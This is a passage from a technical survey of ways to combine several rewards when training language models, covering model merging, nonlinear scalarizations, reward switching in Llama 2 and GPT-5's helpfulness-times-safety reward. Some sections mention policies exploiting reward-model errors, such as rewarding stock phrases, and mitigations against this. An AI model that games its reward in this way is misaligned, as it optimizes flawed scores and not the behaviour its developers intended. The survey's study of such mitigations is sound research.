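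For real models, Xie and colleagues give each model one main reward, with a weight of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, and divide the rest equally among the others. They pick the main weight by comparing hypervolumes after a fifth of the training. They then combine the models, using coefficients that make the combined training weights match the user's. With two rewards and a main weight of 0.7, a user who wants weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gets coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25, since 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. A user who cares only about the first reward gets 1.75 and −0.75. Preferences this extreme require extrapolating beyond the two trained models, which the hypotheses behind rewarded soups do not cover.

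In the next table, hypervolume has its usual direction, so higher is better.

| Rewards | Rewarded soups | Multi-objective decoding | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Helpful and humorous | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Faithful and preferred summaries | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |

On three pairs of rewards for answering questions, the gains over rewarded soups were smaller, for instance from 0.82 to 0.86. Some of the improvement may arise because Bone Soup also moves the merged parameters further from the starting model, by 10% to 50% of the change that training made. For small changes, this has about the same effect as weakening the KL penalty, and it raises rewards whatever the models were trained on.

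### Coefficients that depend on the prompt

Fixed coefficients apply the same mixture to every prompt, but a risky question and a harmless one may need different mixtures. In *Evolutionary Soups* (August 2026), Kong, Staab and colleagues found that using the user's reward weights directly as coefficients lost up to 24.7% of the attainable score on a summarization task.

Their method keeps one adapter per reward on a shared Llama 2 model. At each layer, a small gating network reads the model's internal state and decides how much each adapter contributes, so the mixture can change with the prompt and from layer to layer. The researchers find good gating networks by an evolutionary search:

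1. Create 20 random gating networks for two rewards, or 40 for three.
2. Make new ones by combining the parameters of existing networks and adding small random changes.
3. Score all of them on a fresh batch of prompts.
4. Keep the set that dominates the largest area, adding one network at a time, and return to step 2.

When a user states a preference, the system picks the gating network that scored best for it. The search takes a lot of computation because every candidate has to generate text, but it only has to be done once.

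On three tasks, the method had the highest average weighted reward among methods that can change the trade-off without retraining. The only approach that did better was retraining for each weighting, and only on the task of making an assistant harmless, helpful and humorous. Kong and colleagues attribute this gap to the fixed adapters, which can't be combined to produce every model that full training can.

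The researchers also argue that evolutionary search helps by reaching nonconvex parts of the Pareto front. That can't explain the higher weighted rewards, because a policy in one of those parts never has the highest weighted sum. The layer-by-layer coefficients are a more likely cause. On the one task where the researchers tested this, using a single set of coefficients for all layers gave a much worse front. The evidence is limited because most of the competing methods had only one training run and the scores come from the same reward models that guided the search.

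### When merging fails

In *Model soups need only one ingredient*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) took 70 image classifiers, all trained from the same pretrained model on the same images but with different settings, and merged all 2,415 possible pairs. Many merged models did worse than the better of their two originals on both familiar and unusual images. Pairs that improved on both kinds of image had usually changed their parameters in similar directions. A rule that added a model to the average only if its changes were similar enough worked about as well as selecting models by their validation scores.

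This is a concern for models trained on different rewards, since conflicting rewards are likely to push their parameters in different directions. But low similarity may be less harmful there, because all 70 classifiers had the same goal and the differences between them were mostly noise, whereas a helpfulness model and a safety model should differ.

Long training can also make the merged model worse. *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies models trained on different image tasks. Longer training makes each model better at its own task but also moves their weights apart, and the paper's theory predicts that the merged model first improves and then gets worse. In tests with two sizes of ResNet, an image-recognition network, the merged model's loss didn't keep falling as training went on. But when Rame and colleagues doubled the training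 length for news summaries and image captions, merging still worked. Their summarization models trained only small adapters, which may have kept the weights close enough to merge.

Before relying on averaging, a team can test it by merging two of its models in equal parts, running all three on the same prompts, and comparing each reward separately. If the originals average 0.9 and 0.3 on helpfulness, the merged model should reach at least 0.6, and the same check applies to safety. A merged model that falls short on both is worse than choosing one of the originals at random for each request. In that case, the team could save earlier checkpoints and merge those, train on mixed rewards as in Bone Soups, or accept the extra compute of token-by-token mixing.

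### Averaging reward models

Averaging parameters can also improve a single reward. In *WARM* (2024), short for weight averaged reward models, Alexandre Rame and a team at Google DeepMind trained several reward models from a shared starting point on the same preference data, but with different training settings. They then averaged the models' parameters to make the reward harder to exploit. The coefficients don't express a trade-off because all the models measure the same objective.

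The more familiar way to combine reward models is to average their scores, which requires running every model on every response. Averaging their parameters instead produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. It can also reduce errors more. Suppose the reward a model gives for some feature of the text, such as a stock phrase, is the product uv, where u detects the feature and v turns it into reward. One model has learned to reward the feature by accident, with u = v = 1, and another doesn't respond to it, with u = v = 0. Averaging their scores leaves half the error, while averaging their parameters leaves a quarter, since u and v both become 0.5. A feature that both models learned keeps its full effect under either method.

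This fits the team's tests with deliberately mislabeled comparisons, in which averaging the models' parameters reproduced fewer of the false labels than averaging their scores did. On a summarization task, a policy trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. But averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. If the human judges consistently preferred longer answers, every reward model will have learned to reward length, and the averaged model will reward it too.

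## Training on a nonlinear utility or rule

No choice of non-negative reward weights makes response c, the partial answer with a warning, score highest, so designers who want c have to combine the rewards in another way. If each response is judged on its own, as under ESR, the training software only has to apply a nonlinear function to each response's reward vector and pass the result to GRPO like any other reward. Tasks with many steps and preferences about average rewards need different algorithms.

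### Four nonlinear ways to score a reward vector

Chebyshev scalarization measures how far a reward vector falls short of an ideal point **z**, which is at least as high on every objective as anything available:

$$u(\mathbf{r}) = -\max_k\; w_k\,(z_k - r_k)$$

Only the largest weighted gap from the ideal point counts. With an ideal point of (1, 1) and weights of 0.5 each, the largest weighted gap is 0.5 for a and b but 0.3 for c, so c is the best choice. It remains so as long as the weight on helpfulness is between 0.375 and 0.625. If the designers apply the formula to average rewards, an even mix of a and b is better than c, with a largest gap of 0.25.

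Because the smaller gaps don't count, a response worth (0.4, 0.9) ties with c even though it is much safer. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) breaks such ties by adding a small multiple of the sum of all the weighted gaps. The ideal point can also cause trouble. Vamplew and colleagues note that researchers typically set it to the highest return seen so far on each objective, so the utility function changes during training.

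The formula has a kink where two gaps are equal, and gradient-based training on averages can jump back and forth between objectives there. A smooth version removes the kink:

$$u_\mu(\mathbf{r}) = -\mu \log \sum_k e^{\,w_k (z_k - r_k)/\mu}$$

A small μ gives nearly the original formula, and a large μ gives nearly a weighted sum. With equal weights and μ = 0.1, c scores −0.37 and a scores −0.50. With μ = 1, c scores −0.99 and a scores −0.97. The order changes at a μ of about 0.61, so a team that wants c needs to keep μ below that value.

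Thresholded lexicographic ordering puts one objective first until it reaches a threshold θ, and then looks at the next. For helpfulness $r_1$ and safety $r_2$, both between 0 and 1, a simple form is

$$u(r_1, r_2) = \begin{cases} r_1 & \text{if } r_2 \ge \theta \\ r_2 - 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Subtracting 1 ensures that every response below the threshold scores lower than every response above it. With a threshold of 0.4, c passes and outscores the refusal because it is more helpful, but raising the threshold to 0.41 makes c fail and score lower than the refusal. A tiny error in the safety score can reverse the ranking in the same way.

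Economists developed welfare functions to judge how fairly a policy treats several people, and designers can use them with objectives in place of people. The Nash welfare function is the geometric mean of the d rewards:

$$u(\mathbf{r}) = \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{d} r_k\Big)^{1/d}$$

A zero on any objective makes the whole score zero, so the function needs rewards with a meaningful zero point, which reward models trained on comparisons lack. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) replaces the product with a sum of log(r + λ) to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, but this adjustment can change the ranking. With λ = 1, which the paper uses to illustrate its theory, the full answer, a, scores 0.69 and c scores 0.67. Response c scores higher only if λ is below 0.8, as it is in the paper's experiments, which use λ = 10⁻⁸.

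The generalized Gini function sorts the rewards from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight:

$$u(\mathbf{r}) = \sum_k \omega_k\, r_{(k)}, \qquad r_{(1)} \le r_{(2)} \le \dots, \quad \omega_1 > \omega_2 > \dots$$

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, response a scores 0.2 and response c scores 0.4. Response c wins only if the first weight is above 0.6. The function treats the objectives as interchangeable, so designers can't use it to make safety count more than helpfulness unless they rescale the rewards first.

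| Rule | a | b | c | Half a, half b (averages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, equal weights | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.25 |
| Safety threshold of 0.4, then helpfulness | −1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Nash | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Generalized Gini, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

All four rules rank c first among single responses but rank the even mix above c when applied to averages. In this example, the choice between ESR and SER matters more than the choice of formula.

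The distinction also affects the theoretical claim in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) that a convex coverage set always contains a policy that is best under the Gini function. For single responses, c is a counterexample, because the coverage set needs only a and b, which score 0.2 each. The claim holds if random policies are allowed and the set includes the mixes of a and b.

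### When past rewards change the best next action

The Bellman equation lets an algorithm choose an action by looking only at future rewards. This works for a weighted sum, because the rewards already collected add the same amount to every option. Peng and colleagues show how it fails when the goal is to maximize the product of two totals. Suppose an agent has collected (0, 10) and can now earn either (1, 1) or (10, 0). Judged by future rewards alone, the first option is better, because its product is 1 and the second's is 0. But the first option brings the totals to (1, 11), with a product of 11, while the second brings them to (10, 10), with a product of 100, so the agent should take the second.

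The best policy may also need to take different actions in the same place at different times. In another of their examples, a taxi has three time steps and can give rides in neighborhood A or neighborhood B. Driving between them takes one step. Starting in A, the taxi can complete three rides there, two in B, or one in each. The Nash function favors one in each, so the taxi has to give a ride in A and then, while still in A, drive to B.

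For ESR, the remedy is again to add the accumulated reward **g** and the time to the state. With t of T steps left, the best achievable value satisfies

$$
\begin{aligned}
V(s, \mathbf{g}, 0) &= u(\mathbf{g}) \\
V(s, \mathbf{g}, t) &= \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; V\big(s',\; \mathbf{g} + \gamma^{T-t}\mathbf{R}(s,a),\; t-1\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line applies the utility function once, to the final total. The second chooses the action with the best average result, keeping track of how each action changes the total. Peng and colleagues' algorithm rounds each accumulated reward down to a multiple of α, so it considers only finitely many totals. If the utility function is smooth and the reward for each action in each state is fixed and bounded, a small enough α guarantees a policy within any chosen distance of the best ESR.

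The running time is proportional to

$$|S|^2\,|A|\,\Big(\frac{T}{\alpha}\Big)^{d}$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and d is the number of objectives. With 100 steps and an α of 1, the grid of possible totals has 10,000 points for two objectives and 10 billion for five. The guarantee also requires a smaller α for longer tasks. Doubling the number of steps then multiplies the grid by 16 for two objectives and by 1,024 for five. Hard thresholds fall outside the guarantee altogether, because they aren't smooth.

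In the main test, a taxi on a 15-by-15 grid serves several queues of passengers for 100 steps, and each queue is an objective. The table shows average utility over ten runs:

| Method | Nash, 2 queues | Nash, 5 queues | Lowest total, 2 queues | Lowest total, 5 queues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighted sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q-learning that considers past rewards | 5.34 | 1.18 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Taking turns between policies for single queues | 6.41 | 0 | 4.07 | 0 |
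| Peng and colleagues' algorithm | 7.56 | 2.31 | 3.00 | 1.70 |

The weighted sum scores zero because it always leaves at least one queue unserved. The new algorithm does best in three of the four columns. In the fourth, taking turns beats it, so its policy there can't be optimal. The experiments used a coarser α than the guarantee requires, so this result doesn't contradict the theorem. The algorithm also needs the probabilities of moving between states as input. Peng and colleagues describe a companion method that learns these probabilities, but they test only the planning step.

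A language model that writes a single response doesn't have this problem, but an agent that receives rewards over many steps does if it can't observe the rewards it has received so far.

### Optimizing averages directly

Under SER, the utility depends on averages over all episodes, which the history of one episode doesn't contain. If random policies are acceptable, designers can instead optimize over occupancy measures, the tables described earlier that record how often a policy takes each action in each state. The problem becomes

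$$\max_{x}\; u\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,\mathbf{R}(s,a)\Big)$$

where x must satisfy the same linear equations as before. The expression inside u is linear in x. If u is concave, meaning that the average of two value vectors is worth at least the average of their utilities, every local optimum is a global one and standard methods can find it. The Chebyshev, Nash and generalized Gini functions are all concave. A threshold on an average isn't, as a utility, but designers can add it as one more linear constraint.

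In the earlier problem with two states and actions x and y, the designers might want to maximize the smaller of the two values. The best deterministic policy in the earlier table gives (6.5, 8), so the smaller value is 6.5. The best random policy chooses y 12.5% of the time in state 1 and x otherwise, which gives (7.25, 7.25).

Large problems have too many states for such a table. There, a team can follow the gradient of the utility, which for a smooth function is

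$$\nabla u(\mathbf{V}^\pi) = \sum_k \frac{\partial u}{\partial V_k}\, \nabla V_k^\pi$$

The gradient of a nonlinear utility of average rewards equals the gradient of a weighted sum whose weights are the slopes of the utility function at the current averages. If the utility is the product of helpfulness and safety, a model that averages 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety would train with a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on safety. The team can measure the averages on recent batches, recompute the weights and keep its existing training algorithm.

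In the three-response example, this method heads for the even mix again, so no user gets the partial answer.

### Finding the policies that no weights select

A team may not know the utility function yet and may want every useful trade-off, including the ones in the dents of the front. Röpke and colleagues do this by dividing the space of possible value vectors and searching one part at a time. Their method, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation or IPRO, would handle the three responses as follows:

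1. Find the best response for each objective alone, which gives a and b. All other Pareto-optimal responses must lie in the box between (0, 0) and (1, 1).
2. Search for a response that beats the lower corner, (0, 0), on both objectives. The search returns c.
3. Discard everything that c dominates. Also discard everything better than c on both objectives, because the search would have returned that instead. Two rectangles remain, one for more helpful but less safe responses and one for the reverse.
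4. Search each rectangle from its own lower corner. Both searches fail, so a, b and c are the complete front.

At every stage, the remaining rectangles limit how far an undiscovered policy can be from the nearest known one, and the team can stop once this distance is small enough. The number of searches grows quickly with the number of objectives. If each objective runs from 0 to 1 and the tolerance is 0.1, the worst case is 19 searches for two objectives and 3,439 for four.

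The guarantee assumes that each search finds a suitable policy whenever one exists. Efficient methods can do this for random policies when the environment is known and small. The search is NP-hard for deterministic policies that may use memory, so finding an exact answer can take impractically long. Röpke and colleagues therefore train neural networks on the Chebyshev formula with the tie-breaking term, and add a procedure that repairs the map when a later result shows that an earlier search failed.

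The next table shows the largest distance between a point on the front and the nearest policy found, averaged over five runs. Lower is better. The front is an estimate that pools the results of all the methods.

| Method | Deep Sea Treasure (2 objectives) | Minecart (3) | MO-Reacher (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
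| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS (weighted sums) | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.50 |
| Envelope Q-learning (weighted sums) | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

IPRO runs its searches with ordinary single-reward algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN). On Deep Sea Treasure, where the front is not convex, IPRO found every trade-off in most runs, but the two weighted-sum methods could not. On Minecart, whose designers intended a convex front, the weighted-sum methods came closest. IPRO tends to need more training steps than Pareto Conditioned Networks on Deep Sea Treasure because it learns one policy per search.

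### Random outcomes and noisy estimates

Many existing algorithms fail when a nonlinear utility is combined with SER, deterministic policies and random events. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) studied this with the spaceship task described earlier. The fastest fixed plan with at least an 88% chance of success is to fly past the pirates on the way out and take the safe route home.

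The researchers trained multi-objective Q-learning on the task 20 times, with accumulated expected rewards added to the state. Only one run ended with the best plan. When they gradually reduced the learning rate to zero, which makes the estimates steadier, all 20 runs settled on the same wrong plan, which took the safe route out and risked the pirates on the way home.

This happens because the ship earns its success reward only when it returns. When it reaches the other planet, its accumulated success reward is zero whichever route it took. From there, flying past the pirates meets the 88% threshold and is faster than the safe route, so the agent always chooses it. The agent then has to take the safe route on the way out to keep the whole trip above the threshold. To choose correctly at the second planet, it would have to account for the trips that failed before reaching it.

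Ding and colleagues tried three remedies, all with a falling learning rate:

| Remedy | Result on the original task | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Give a reward of −1 when the ship is lost | Best plan in all 20 runs | Adding one intermediate state brings back the wrong plan |
| Include statistics from all episodes in each choice | Best plan in all 20 runs | Moving the time costs to the other leg makes it choose the wrong plan |
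| Commit to a complete plan at the start | Failed in only one run across all versions of the task | The number of plans grows exponentially |

The last remedy works because it removes choices along the way, but it is practical only for tiny problems. Two states with three actions each give nine plans, and ten such states give 59,049.

Nonlinear rules also magnify errors in the reward estimates. Vamplew and colleagues simulated an agent that chooses among ten known policies in a version of Deep Sea Treasure but overestimates both rewards of every policy by the same amount. This error doesn't change which policy a weighted sum selects, because all the totals rise equally. Chebyshev scalarization led to some wrong choices. The threshold rule was wrong in many cases even with a very small error, and almost every time as the error grew, because policies just below the threshold appeared to meet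 it.

An agent can learn the wrong policy even when the environment is deterministic. In a version of the earlier three-reward example, the agent itself chooses between the two outcomes with a utility of 9. If it picks at random, it still learns the average of their rewards, which has a utility of only 5, and may then prefer the alternative with a utility of 7. Always breaking such ties the same way reduced the share of runs that ended with the wrong policy by almost 30 percentage points.

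Ding and colleagues suggest methods that adjust a whole policy at once instead of choosing actions from stored values. GRPO is such a method and keeps no value estimates, so these particular failures don't occur when it trains a language model with one nonlinear reward per response.

### Switching between reward models

Developers of language models have mostly used simpler rules, which they apply to one response at a time. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, describes an early one. The reward came from either a safety model or a helpfulness model, never from both:

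$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{safe}} & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } r_{\text{safe}} < 0.15 \\ r_{\text{help}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The team had tagged prompts that might lead to unsafe responses. On a tagged prompt, only safety counts, so the refusal b scores highest and the model gets no reward for making its refusal useful. On an untagged prompt, a gets its safety score of 0, b gets its helpfulness score of 0, and c scores highest with 0.4.

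On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that the 0.15 threshold flagged were unsafe (precision of 0.89), but it missed 45% of the unsafe responses (recall of 0.55). On an untagged prompt, the model could earn the full helpfulness reward for the missed responses.

The rule also compares scores from two different models as if they had the same meaning. A flagged response with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while a safe but useless response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets 0.05, so training would favor the unsafe one. Subtracting 1 from every flagged score, as in the threshold formula above, would prevent this.

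### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used a product to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, score each response to a safety-related prompt for helpfulness h and safety s, both from 0 to 1, and set the reward to

$$r = h \times s$$

A response that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy scores 1 for safety, a severe violation scores 0, and minor violations score in between. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safer alternatives.

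Indirect helpfulness changes the outcome of the three-response example. A bare refusal still earns 0, and c earns 0.16. But a refusal with good alternatives might score 0.3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which gives it the highest reward, 0.3. A partial answer would have to be safer, more helpful or both to beat it.

The aim is to maximize helpfulness strictly within the policy, but multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores doesn't fully enforce the policy. A response that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety gets a reward of 0.54, more than a fully compliant response that scores 0.5 for helpfulness. Designers who can't accept this trade-off need a threshold, or a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, as in Safe RLHF.

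Yuan and colleagues compared the new training with the older kind, which rewards a model for refusing or complying correctly. In a controlled experiment, two models differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who judged 2,000 prompts related to illicit behavior without seeing OpenAI's policy, gave these results:

| Models compared | Safe responses | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
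| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| Released: o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| Released: GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completion training) | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also milder. On prompts about biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But these two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the training method. In that pair, the new method did slightly worse on openly malicious requests, though the researchers think the extra failures were mostly minor.

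Even the controlled experiment changes more than the reward. The new method also uses different example responses before reinforcement learning begins, and it replaces a reward for correct refusals rather than a weighted sum. The results show that multiplying two scores can work at scale, but not how much better this is than a well-chosen weighted sum of the same scores.

Multiplying scores weakens the learning signal when one of them is low. If every response in a group has a safety score of 0.2, raising helpfulness by 0.1 adds only 0.02 to the reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales such small differences back up. But if every safety score is 0, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt, even if some responses came closer to being safe. The sum of log-sigmoids that Wang and colleagues use avoids this problem because it stays steep for poor responses.

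### Taking the lowest score

Another rule is to score each response with several reward models and use the lowest score as the reward. With one model for helpfulness and one for safety, a and b get 0 and c gets 0.4. Raising the higher score doesn't change the reward, so a response with a safety score of 0.3 gets the same reward whether its helpfulness score is 0.4 or 0.9.

More often, all the models measure the same objective, and training on the lowest score protects against a policy that exploits one model's errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* studies such ensembles. Suppose a stock phrase gets 3.0 from one model but 0.5 and 0.4 from two others. The average is 1.3, which may still make the phrase worth using, but the lowest score is 0.4.

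Taking the lowest score tends to underestimate the reward. If the errors of five models are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the lowest score is on average 1.16 below the true one. GRPO subtracts the group average, which would cancel this bias if it were the same for every response. But the models' scores tend to differ most on unusual responses, so the rule penalizes those even when they are good. Like averaging, it also can't correct an error that all the models share.

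Arbitrary offsets in the reward models' scores cancel out of a weighted sum, but they matter under a nonlinear utility or rule. Suppose the rule uses the lowest score. If one model's scores are 5 points lower than the others', its score will nearly always be the lowest, and training will in effect use that model alone. Subtracting the score of a reference response, as in the log-sigmoid method, removes the offset.

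### Paying for one objective only after another

A gate makes one reward available only if another reaches a threshold. The conditional length reward that Liu and colleagues used in their mathematics experiment is an example. With 1 point each for correctness and length, it changes the total for only one kind of answer:

| Answer | Ordinary sum | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |
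| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |

No weighted sum of the two original rewards gives the ranking in the last column. The two wrong answers would tie only if brevity had a weight of zero, but then the two correct answers would tie as well. The team can still treat the gated reward as a new objective and add it to the correctness reward as usual, so the training algorithm doesn't change.

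With GDPO and a 7-billion-parameter model, the gate raised accuracy on AIME, the competition test, from 53.1% to 57.7%. The model scored 55.4% before training, so training with the ordinary length reward lowered its accuracy, while training with the gated one raised it. The gate also increased the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. On MATH, an easier test that requires less lengthy reasoning, accuracy was 93.9% either way, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.1% to 1.4%.

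With GRPO, the gate raised AIME accuracy only from 50.2% to 53.3%, still below the untrained model's, even though far more answers exceeded the length limit than with GDPO. A gate doesn't guarantee that the model will use the extra length well.

The gate also removes the learning signal when it stays closed. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 44% chance of containing no correct one. With the ordinary sum, the model would still learn from that group to write shorter answers, but with the gate, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing. A team can reduce this problem by sampling more answers per problem, adding easier problems or giving partial credit for the main objective.

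A rule can also gate some rewards and not others. Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for the share of tests its program passed, and gave it a length reward only if the program passed them all. They then added a reward for running without errors, which a program could earn even if it failed its tests. On the CodeContests benchmark, the share of programs with errors fell from 13.2% to 2.5% with GDPO, while the pass rate barely changed, from 65.8% to 65.6%. The share of overlong responses rose from 14.3% to 15.8%.
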